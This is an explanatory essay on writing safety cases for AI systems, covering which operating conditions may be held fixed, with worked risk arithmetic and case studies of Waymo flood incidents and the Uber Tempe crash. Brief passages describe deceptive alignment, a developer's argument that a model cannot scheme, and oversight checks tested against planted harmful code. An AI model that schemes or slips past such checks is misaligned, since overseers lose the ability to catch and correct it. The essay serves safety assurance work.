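# Which operating conditions an AI safety case may hold fixed and which it must model

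## What a safety case says about operating conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operating context. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models. The definition used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from a British defence standard and ends with the words "for a given application in a given environment".

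The environment of an AI system includes the people who use it, the people who attack it, the staff who oversee it and the software it can operate. An operating condition is any fact about this environment that the safety claim depends on. A developer can record some of these conditions once and treat them as fixed. Others change over the years or because of the system itself, and an argument that treats them as constant can reach a false conclusion even if its evidence is sound.

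In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the operator knows the plant and so must show how to reach it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they looked sensible, and that nobody has conclusive evidence that they work.

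### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers initially presume that the system is unsafe.

Suppose a parcel company puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The assistant runs on a language model that the company rents from a supplier, and it can look up orders. One obvious worry is that it will give a customer's home address to somebody else. A small safety case for that one hazard might look like this:

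- **Top-level claim:** while it runs on the company's website, the assistant is acceptably unlikely to give a customer's address to another person.
- **Sub-claim 1:** the lookup tool returns only the orders of the account that is logged in. *Evidence:* a code review and a set of access tests.
- **Sub-claim 2:** the assistant has no other source of addresses. *Evidence:* an inventory of everything connected to it.
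- **Sub-claim 3:** the person logged in is the customer. *Evidence:* none. The company trusts its login system.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these. Here, the argument is that the assistant gets addresses only through the tool, the tool returns only the account holder's own addresses, and the account holder is the person typing, so nobody else sees them.

The company treats the third sub-claim as a fixed condition, meaning that it assumes the claim stays true. It could instead have made this a modelled condition by including in the analysis how and why it changes. The company would then have estimated how many accounts thieves take over each month, and whether that number would rise once thieves learned that a hijacked account gives them access to a helpful assistant.

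### Boundary, scope and validity period

The system boundary separates what the safety case assures from the environment it relies on but does not assure. The parcel company has drawn its boundary around the model, its instructions and the lookup tool, leaving the login system outside. Had it included the login system, it would have had to give its reviewers evidence about stolen passwords. Engineers have long used such boundaries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guidance page for equipment projects, allows a project to argue that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration, though the argument holds only as long as somebody keeps System B in that configuration.

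Scope is the range of conditions under which the safety case holds. Buhl and colleagues wrote the early formulation for frontier AI, and they want a scope statement to contain the following:

- a detailed specification of the system and its intended deployment, such as whether outsiders can download the model or only reach it over the internet;
- the changes to the system or its deployment that the case already covers, and the changes that call for an updated case;
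- any other restrictions, in particular the time for which the case holds, the assumptions behind it (a safeguard resists attempts to bypass it, say) and excluded uses such as medical diagnosis.

A safety case's validity period is the time for which the case is claimed to hold. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example. They add in a footnote that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses. A document that excludes medical diagnosis, for example, does not by itself stop users from asking about their symptoms.

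They also sketch a scope statement for an imaginary model, and it shows both ways of treating a condition. The model is open to anyone with a free online account. Its developer expects users to get more out of it over time through better prompts and surrounding software, so the safety case includes a buffer: a year of such improvements, plus the gains from a stated amount of further training. Once the real gains exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. This is modelling, if of a simple kind. The same sketch has an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. Whether that person has time to read the flags, and what happens if there are a thousand a day, the sketch leaves open. (Its authors offer it as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.)

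### Where the notations put conditions

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is a box called a goal, and the goals or evidence that support it go underneath. Conditions go in side boxes. One type is for assumptions, and Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software vendor's manual, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Another is for context, which applies to the goal it is attached to and everything below that goal.

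Context boxes can be ambiguous. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) discusses a textbook diagram in which the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has a context box labelled "Control System Definition", and finds three ways to read the box. It might assert that the system in operation matches the definition, identify which system the argument is about, or point the reader to a document with more detail. The box contains a definite claim only under the first reading. That claim could be false, so a reviewer has to check it.

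Graydon shows how this gap can leave a condition unchecked. A reviewer reads a box about the operating context as a limit on the situations the argument covers, and sees nothing to verify. A second person opens the referenced document, finds a statement of how people will use the system, and wrongly assumes that the reviewer has confirmed it. Graydon proposes using context boxes only to explain terms and putting anything that could be false elsewhere, where reviewers will look for support. In his reworked example of an insulin pump, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide. This definition is clear, but it means that the argument doesn't cover patients who ignore the guide.

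The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), whose working group now maintains GSN, later distinguished some of these readings. In its *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), a context box holds either a reference to a document or an "axiomatic claim", which is accepted as true without further support. A context box can therefore still contain a factual condition with no supporting evidence.

The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has three kinds of element. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a statement that is true or false, an argument as the rule that connects a claim to what supports it, and evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts. CAE has no context element, as Graydon points out, so writers have to put conditions into the wording of the claims or add them as separate claims.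 Lee and colleagues distinguish absolute claims, that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, from constrained claims, that it is safe under conditions such as text-only input, internal data and authorised employees. A safety claim is hard to write without any conditions, and even their example of an absolute claim covers document summarisation "within approved enterprise environments".

### "Safe, given C" and plain "safe"

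The Ministry of Defence guidance recommends the claim "System X is acceptably safe to operate within Operating Concept Y" over "System X is acceptably safe", because the shorter claim is too simple to be of much use. This is good advice on clear writing, but the longer claim is logically weaker, because a system that is safe is also safe within Y, while a system that is safe within Y may be unsafe in other conditions.

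Call the operating condition C. "Safe, given C" is a conditional claim, and it can be true even if C never holds for a single day. The people who decide whether to deploy the system need the unconditional claim, because once they release it the public bears the whole risk, whatever becomes of C. The two are related by elementary probability:

risk = P(C) × P(harm if C holds) + P(not C) × P(harm if C fails)

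Evidence that developers gather while C holds helps estimate the second factor, P(harm if C holds), but may not help estimate the other terms. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's yearly chance of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people is one in a hundred million if C holds and one in a thousand if C fails. Buhl and colleagues' sketch treats the risk of such an event as unacceptable from one in ten million per year, so the system is ten times below the limit as long as C holds. But if C has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the overall risk is about one in a hundred thousand, a hundred times the limit, and more testing under C would not reveal this. To get back under the limit, the developer would need C's yearly chance of failing to be below about one in eleven thousand.

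When a developer holds C fixed, the argument no longer covers whether C will hold. An operations team or a supplier may be responsible for checking that, or nobody may be. This is often harmless, because no analysis can represent everything, and the parcel company does not need to model the electricity grid. Whether a condition may stay fixed depends on things like how fast it can change and whether the system itself can change it.

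There are ways to keep the question inside. Habli and colleagues start their system-level argument from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and support it with one branch for operation within the defined context and another for operation outside it. Lee and colleagues describe a claim in which the system is safe within tested limits and moves to a safe state, by halting or handing over to a person, when it leaves them. Either approach puts P(harm if C fails) back on the page. The second one also needs something that can tell when the limits have been crossed, which for a chatbot is a good deal harder than for a boiler. How to word the top-level claim for a frontier model remains an open problem, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

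### Why general-purpose AI is harder

A railway signalling system does one job to a written specification, so its engineers can list the ways it fails, test it against fixed requirements, and expect the safety argument to hold until the design changes. General-purpose AI is harder to assess this way. People use a chatbot for whatever occurs to them, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one. Developers also discover what a model can do after training it, and sometimes after releasing it, so the list of hazards is never final.

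Lee and colleagues stress that the model's behaviour also depends heavily on prompts, connected tools, retrieved documents and users' working routines. The parcel company could change its assistant's risks in an afternoon by connecting it to the complaints database. The supplier could also change them by updating the rented model without telling the company, whereas aircraft software stays unchanged after certification.

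Engineers from the older industries can fairly reply that their conditions drift too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with human operators, partial information and operational drift. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care wards where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse sets up an infusion, but nurses sometimes go ahead without one because the patient cannot wait or the doctor is busy. Anyone who automates that task based on the written procedure is wrongly treating the order of these steps as fixed.

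The reply seems mostly right, and it narrows the difference between AI and older industries. According to Lee and colleagues, AI is special in where the uncertainty lies and when it arises. An infusion pump on a ward is still the pump the manufacturer tested, even if the nurses' habits have changed, whereas a rented language model may itself have changed. The older industries' methods for noticing drift should therefore carry over to AI better than their habit of certifying one configuration and holding it fixed.

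Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, most of them about AI, and found that at most a tenth link their claims to monitoring and governance once the system is in operation.

### Arguments that look only at deployment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that frontier AI researchers often make the safety argument only after a model is finished. They test the model for dangerous capabilities and argue from the results that the developer may release it. The paper compares this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with bird-strike tests as one step among many. No one in that industry would accept that an aircraft is safe just because the test planes had not crashed.

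The criticism bears on operating conditions because earlier decisions have settled many of them before the writer of the safety case receives a finished model. Feakins and colleagues mention filtering training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and choosing an architecture whose reasoning humans cannot read. If overseers were going to rely on reading that reasoning, the choice of architecture has removed a condition of their oversight before anyone drafted a claim about it. A writer who joins at deployment can only record such decisions as given, while one involved earlier could have argued for different ones.

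This reading of Buhl and colleagues is a little harsh. Their paper calls for a living document, which the developer builds up during development and updates after release, at regular intervals or when agreed triggers occur. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find it too brief. Their alternative is a GSN diagram that covers two hazards. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They divide the controls for each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment. The diagram is an illustration and uses evidence from published research instead of test results from one real system.

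A safety case made in stages improves on a single argument on launch day, but the extra stages do not determine which conditions the case must model. A developer can hold a condition fixed for a system's whole life as easily as for one release decision. More stages give the developer more chances to check whether that condition still holds, provided that somebody wrote it down.

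## When a condition may be held fixed

Some conditions have to stay fixed, but a bad choice of which ones can hide more risk than the safety case reports. Suppose that a system's annual probability of causing serious harm is 0.0001 in a year when condition C holds and 0.01 in a year when C fails, and that C has a 5 per cent chance of failing. By the law of total probability, the rule used earlier to combine the two cases, the overall risk is:

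0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

This is about six times the risk stated in a safety case that assumes C holds. Most of the total, 0.0005, comes from the years in which C fails, so the total would still be five times the stated risk even if the system were perfectly safe under C. Each percentage point added to the probability that C fails raises the total by about as much as the stated risk.

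The sum doesn't show why C might fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the same identity to split catastrophic risk and warn that it doesn't explain causes. The 5 per cent could come from bad luck, attackers or the system itself, and the developer would need a different remedy for each.

### Five tests

The tests below apply the causal questions to one condition at a time. The ideas behind them come from several fields, but the combined list is original to this reference, and no standards body has adopted it.

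1. **Control:** can the developer enforce the condition? Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, distinguish access that a mechanism blocks from access that a policy merely forbids.
2. **Independence:** is the condition unaffected by the system, its users and its safeguards? The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem for economic forecasts in 1976.
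3. **Slowness:** does the condition change little within the validity period? The main warning here comes from Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, an account of how working practices drift.
4. **Range:** does the safety claim hold at the worst value in a stated range? Engineers have long used such conservative bounds, and the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work on useful idealisations helps to explain when they are legitimate.
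5. **Watching:** are detection and response together faster than the route to harm? This is a control engineer's question, and both Rasmussen and Sienicki and Sienicki apply it to safety.

A condition doesn't have to pass all five to be held fixed. The table lists the combinations that are enough and two that are not, with examples from the parcel company whose chat assistant looks up customers' orders.

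| Tests passed | May the condition stay fixed? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, if the system cannot reach the means of enforcement | The server blocks the lookup tool from every account except the one logged in |
| Independence and slowness | Yes, for the validity period | The country's postcode format |
| Range, covering every value the condition can take | Yes | The number of simultaneous chats, if the company tested the assistant at the servers' maximum |
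| Range, covering some values, plus watching | Yes, until a trigger | The safety claim holds up to 50 stolen accounts a month, and the assistant shuts down at 40 |
| Independence alone | No | Password leaks at other companies, which can happen overnight |
| Slowness alone | No | The monthly number of stolen accounts, steady for the five years before the assistant existed |

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that requires the developer to review the safety case or restrict the system. Each monitored condition also needs a stated range, so that the people monitoring it know which values are dangerous.

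Developers can easily fool themselves about whether they control a condition, which looks like the easiest test to pass. In a trial safety case for an AI coding agent, Barrett and colleagues require separate support for the claim that a policy is enforced wherever only that policy keeps the agent away from something. They list one such policy, the ban on using the agent for safety paperwork, as a weakness of their own case because staff might break it unnoticed. Control also depends on who runs the system. A company that sells a model may have excellent monitoring in its own offices, but that monitoring doesn't come with the model when a customer buys it.

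A developer could also pass the tests by drawing the system boundary so narrowly that every difficult condition falls outside it. Barrett and colleagues have reviewers check whether a case is coherent only because its boundary was narrowed. The tests therefore apply to conditions both inside and outside the boundary, since harm can start in either place.

### Relationships that change when somebody relies on them

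The independence test guards against a mistake that many economists made in the 1960s. They had good data showing that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and they built forecasting models in which a government could reduce one by accepting more of the other. Lucas objected that the pattern depended on what firms and workers expected. Once a government tried to exploit it, people would come to expect higher inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the gain in employment would disappear.

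A forecaster estimates equations from people's past behaviour, which was partly a response to the policies of the time. A new policy gives people reason to behave differently, so the old equations may fail exactly when the government uses them to judge that policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* criticises standard practice for letting the policy rules change without letting expectations respond.

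In a safety case, the new system or safeguard takes the place of the new policy. The parcel company may have five years of reliable figures on stolen accounts. Thieves produced those figures when a stolen account gave them a list of parcels and not much else. If the assistant makes the same account more useful to them, the old rate describes a world that the launch has ended. More years of old data would make the estimate more precise without making it any more relevant. (Machine-learning researchers study a close relative of this problem, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, under the name performative prediction.)

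Lucas showed that a relationship can shift, but not how far. Keynesian economists looked for such shifts in the data of the 1970s and largely concluded that the decade's combination of inflation and unemployment had other causes. So it would be too strict to require a safety case to model every condition that the system can influence, however slightly. A navigation app slightly changes the traffic it reports on, and for many purposes the change can be ignored. The developer needs to know roughly how large the influence is and whether it feeds back.

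### When the effect feeds back

Feedback is an effect of the system on a condition that in turn changes the system's behaviour or risk. Suppose that launching the assistant leads directly to 100 extra stolen accounts, and that what thieves learn from every two stolen accounts gets them into one more. The first 100 lead to another 50, those to 25, and so on. Write g for the share of each round's effect that returns in the next round, here 0.5. The rounds add up to

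total effect = direct effect × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = direct effect / (1 − g)

for g between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5 the total is double the direct effect, so the company should expect 200 stolen accounts. At g = 0.9 the total is ten times the direct effect. At g = 1 or more the formula no longer applies, because each round is at least as large as the last and the effect grows without limit.

A test that covers only the first round will miss all of this. If the company ran a week-long trial and thieves needed a month to use what they had learned, the trial would measure the direct effect correctly but understate the total effect by half, or by nine-tenths if g were 0.9.

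The formula simplifies by assuming that g stays constant, whereas real thieves eventually run out of easy accounts. Sienicki and Sienicki add that analysts have to establish the direction and strength of feedback for each system, and that feedback can also dampen a disturbance. For instance, customers who hear about thefts may choose better passwords. The formula is most useful as a warning about conditions near g = 1, where an effect that looks modest in each round can dominate the risk.

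### Working practices that drift

Some conditions fail the tests so gradually that nobody notices. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk, pictured a workplace as a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

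Staff try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save time or money. Most variations do no visible harm. But if crossing the safety boundary is irreversible, staff may find out where it was only through an accident.

Extra layers of protection can make it harder to see where safe operation ends. Someone who bypasses one of a plant's several defences notices no immediate effect, because the others still work. Whether one person can safely bypass a defence therefore depends on what people in other departments have already bypassed. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Overloaded trucks, excess passengers, added equipment, a change of harbour and time pressure on the crew all contributed, and different people, each trying to keep costs down, made the decisions behind them.

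The common practice of multiplying the failure probabilities of separate defences can understate the risk if a condition that affects all of them is wrongly held fixed. Suppose a safety case relies on three defences, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if a budget squeeze one year in ten raises each chance to 1 in 10, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000 in those years and about 1 in 10,000 averaged over all years. That is a hundred times the estimate made with the budget held fixed.

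Rasmussen also gives a reason to distrust safety margins. If engineers widen the gap between normal operation and loss of control, people will very likely adapt and use up some of it, as he suggests happened with radar and anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, because a known boundary may be safer than a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

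Rasmussen drew on field studies and on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Disaster reports are a biased sample, because organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves don't appear in them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later simulated his account with a system dynamics model, in which quantities rise and fall according to the pressures on them, and reproduced the drift in a variety of scenarios. This is evidence that the pressures he listed are enough to produce the behaviour he described, but it is much weaker evidence about how strong those pressures are in any real firm.

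Other researchers have treated organisational conditions as variables. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) modelled the safety culture of NASA's crewed space programme. *Going Solid* applied Rasmussen's picture to hospitals, where the operating point moves continuously and stability means only that the movements stay small. Anyone whose safety case relies on "staff review every flagged conversation" should expect that condition to move in a similar way. If the AI system increases the number of flags or the pressure to work quickly, the condition fails the independence test as well as the slowness test.

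### Idealisations that are true enough

A condition can be false as written and still be useful. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points with no size. They know this is wrong, but the simplification helps them see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Barrett and colleagues adopt her term for simplifications in a safety case that are not literally true but are "true enough" to bring out the important structure or risks.

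They distinguish a felicitous falsehood from a useful assumption. People accept a useful assumption to get on with the analysis, and it may turn out to be true or false. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate, and the inaccuracy improves understanding by leaving out distracting detail. The parcel company might assume that every thief knows exactly how its assistant works. Few thieves do, but the assumption focuses the analysis on whether the lookup tool would stop a fully informed one. It also errs on the safe side, because a defence that stops an expert will usually stop a beginner. The assumption that thieves never change their methods is also false, but it is dangerous because it can make a defence look stronger than it is.

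Barrett and colleagues applied the idea to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims, in ways that cause severe harm. They found four candidate idealisations, such as treating an AI's stealth as equivalent to a human's, but none qualified. Three had too little evidence and went onto the list of open objections. The team had already withdrawn the fourth, which assumed that a company's oversight works as well on an AI as on its human employees.

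They withdrew the assumption because it contained no quantity, so no measurement could count against it. The replacement is a target for the share of deliberately planted harmful code changes that the checks must catch, against an adversary who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. That adversary may not exist, but the developer can run the test and fail it. Any condition that a safety case holds fixed likewise needs a stated value and an observation that could prove it wrong.

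The trial was small. Over twelve weeks, four people played the roles of experts and decision-makers for a fictional robotics company, and they gathered no evidence on whether the new controls would work. None of the four idealisations succeeded, but that result comes from one argument and gives little evidence of how often idealisations succeed elsewhere.

### Noticing in time

A developer can sometimes hold an unstable condition fixed by watching it and acting before a change does damage. This works only if

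time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time from the change to the harm

The left-hand side is the response time. Suppose the parcel company's fraud team counts stolen accounts once a month and needs two days to shut the assistant down. This is fast enough if thefts climb gradually over a year. But if a password leak lets thieves into a thousand accounts in one afternoon, the team may not find out for a month. The developer has to use the fastest plausible route to harm, because an average would mostly reflect slow changes, which the team can already catch in time.

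For deployed systems that change repeatedly, Sienicki and Sienicki make a related comparison between the typical interval between important changes and the time needed to assess a change and respond to it. If updates arrive every two weeks and each assessment takes six, the developer will have replaced the version being assessed before the assessment ends. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this lag doesn't prove the safeguards have failed. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may delay an update until the assessment is finished.

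Delaying the update changes the right-hand side of the inequality. In Barrett and colleagues' trial case, code written by the AI agent cannot enter the product until it passes the checks, so a slow check delays the work instead of letting harm through. The case is valid for three months, but any change to the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions suspends the agent's right to merge code until the team repeats the tests. The team therefore maintains the case during the three months without promising that nothing will change.

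Stopping the system may not be enough to count as a response. Barrett and colleagues point out that shutting down a coding agent does nothing about faulty code in robots that customers already own. Fixing that code would mean auditing the shipped software and possibly recalling products, which takes far longer than revoking the agent's access. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem for any shutdown that comes after other people and machines have acted on a system's outputs.

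Monitoring also needs an informative signal. In Rasmussen's words, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that some software signals are shares of a total, such as how engineers divide their effort. When one share rises another must fall, and ordinary anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk. A team that gets many such false alarms will take longer to decide, which lengthens the response time even if the detector is quick.

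### The case for modelling less

A developer does not have to model every condition that fails the tests, because a model adds parameters that often nobody has measured. In the feedback formula, the total effect is five times the direct effect if g is 0.8, ten times if it is 0.9, and twenty times if it is 0.95. Few developers could tell 0.8 from 0.95 before launch. If a developer assumed 0.9 and reported a tenfold increase, the safety case would look more precise than one that left feedback out, but it might rest on no better evidence.

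Economists faced a version of this problem after Lucas's critique. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposed as a remedy a simulation method in which expectations respond to policy, and applied it to versions of two existing models of the American economy. But Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that Lucas's own strategy for evaluating policy is vulnerable to the same critique. Governments also choose policies for reasons, so an analyst who models everyone except the government is still holding fixed something that can change. Grossman responded by modelling the government's choices as well, but it is hard to see a natural place to stop extending the model in this way.

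Krasnovsky notes that a software system's structure can change so often that a learned model is out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict. Rasmussen thought some modelling was unnecessary because, once a plant is running, its operators can collect data on how people perform instead of predicting it. He thought this worked only if the original risk analysis stated its assumptions explicitly, because they become the specification that operators have to keep to.

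These are good objections to elaborate models, but they are weaker as a defence of holding a condition fixed, because doing so also sets parameters. A developer who holds C fixed assumes its chance of failing is zero, and one who ignores feedback assumes g is zero. These values are also guesses, and they sit at the most favourable end of the range.

A conservative bound, a value chosen so that the true risk is no higher than the estimate, often avoids both problems. The crudest bound assumes that C always fails, which gives an annual risk of 0.01 in the opening example. If the people responsible accept that risk, the argument no longer depends on C. If their limit is 0.0005, the developer must show that C's chance of failing is below about 4 per cent, which is usually easier than estimating the chance exactly.

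Bounds work best when everyone agrees which direction is worse and something outside the developer's judgement caps the value. For example, the number of customer accounts caps the number that thieves can steal. But the worse direction isn't always obvious. A reviewer who gets a thousand flags a day will miss some through overload, while one who gets two a year may have forgotten how to handle them. In such cases the developer has to search the whole range for the worst point, not just test the largest value.

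Sometimes the bound is so pessimistic that no useful system could pass. In that case, a more detailed model is justified if the developer has data to estimate its parameters and reports how the result changes across their plausible values.

Some conditions have no credible bound. Attackers may invent a method that nobody has listed, or g may be close enough to 1 that the data cannot rule out runaway growth. The record may also be too short for the harm in question. Rasmussen observed that past accidents cannot guide the design of plants where a single accident would be intolerable. Designers of such plants rely on several independent protections, each of which fails often enough in ordinary operation for staff to measure its failure rate. This helps only if the protections are independent, and the budget example shows they may not be.

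A shorter validity period can provide a bound when the condition itself does not. Suppose that g is at most 1.2 and that each round of feedback takes a month. Counting the direct effect as the first round, the total reaches nearly 40 times the direct effect over twelve rounds, but less than 4 times over three. The benefit is temporary because the next safety case has to start from the level the condition has reached, and the benefit disappears if the rounds can speed up.

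If a developer cannot bound a condition, enforce it or catch its failure in time, the remaining option is to claim less. Barrett and colleagues did this when they found that they could not yet justify deploying the coding agent. They asked instead whether to pay for the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need.

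## Automated driving and the limits of an operating domain

Driverless cars are the clearest example of a system whose safety case may legitimately hold conditions fixed. An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design an automated vehicle. A safety case may take this domain as given if the developer states its limits and the vehicle detects when it is about to cross one and then reaches a safe state, usually by stopping. For example, if the domain excludes blizzards, the developer has to show that the car stays out of them, which is much easier than showing that it can drive in them.

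The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes one such domain. Uber's test cars in Tempe could drive themselves at up to 45 mph, by day or night, on urban and rural roads but not highways, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the geographical limit by preventing operators from switching on the automation away from a route that Uber had mapped, but Uber relied on operators to obey the weather limit.

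### Heavy rain, from the rule to the road

"Heavy rain" is a poor specification because two operators can disagree about what counts as heavy, and a car cannot measure it. A usable limit needs a quantity, such as millimetres of rain per hour or the distance at which the sensors still work. That quantity must also be the one that creates the hazard. Water can stay on a road after the rain has stopped, so a car that measures only rainfall may leave its operating domain without detecting it.

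On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, detected water on a flooded road in San Antonio but did not stop. The city's airport received 4.42 inches of rain that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the taxi slowed down and kept going on the road, which had a 40 mph limit, and the flood swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for a potentially impassable flooded lane.

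A car travelling at 40 mph, about 18 metres per second, needs about 4.5 seconds and 40 metres to stop if it brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. Its sensors therefore have to recognise impassable water from more than 40 metres away. If they recognise it only at 20 metres, the car will enter the water even if the software correctly decides to brake.

The company can also act earlier, by keeping cars off the road. On the day of the accident Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026), and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. That response was quick if measured from 20 April, but Texas Public Radio reports that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the same city earlier that month. The tighter limits also suggest that the car was inside its operating domain when it met the flood, since Waymo had to narrow the domain afterwards.

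Some risk remains even when a company sees bad weather coming. On 18 November 2026, Waymo tracked a storm towards the San Francisco Bay Area, reduced its fleet and then paused the service. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down on another street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Stopping can also cause problems. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo that blocked traffic in May, apparently because of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed easily. A safety case that excludes heavy rain must therefore still estimate how often heavy rain will start before the cars are off the road, and what harm a stationary car can do.

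### The backup driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo owned by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Every stated condition of the operating domain was met, since the road was dry and lit, the car was on a mapped route, and its speed was within the limit. Uber also relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

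The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Time relative to impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s before | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s before | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s before | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, classifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
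| 4.2 to 2.7 s before | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s before | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s before | Classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
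| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s before | Hands over control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after | | Brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that somebody was crossing the road. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The stated domain covered roads and weather but not jaywalking, which people on those roads regularly did.

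Uber suppressed braking for a second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, whose radar could interfere with Uber's. These choices left the operator as the main protection. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

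While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of road one lap earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

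It is tempting to put this down to one employee who broke the rules, and the Board did name her distraction as the probable cause. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year, even though supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the poor monitoring that develops when people supervise a machine that seldom fails. Research in aviation and industrial control had found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. So an improvement in the car can make its backup worse. (People who review code written by an AI may face the same problem.)

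Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 miles and its operator misses one error in ten. Together they fail once in 10,000 miles. If engineers make the car's errors ten times rarer, a safety case that holds the operator's attention fixed will predict one failure in 100,000 miles. But if the operator, with less to do, now misses half the errors, the actual rate is one failure in 20,000 miles. The car and operator together are still safer than before, but their failure rate is five times the predicted rate.

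Uber made it harder for operators to stay attentive when it cut the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other recorded events. A new tablet simplified the recording, and Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection and increased the demands on the remaining operator. A second person in the car would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

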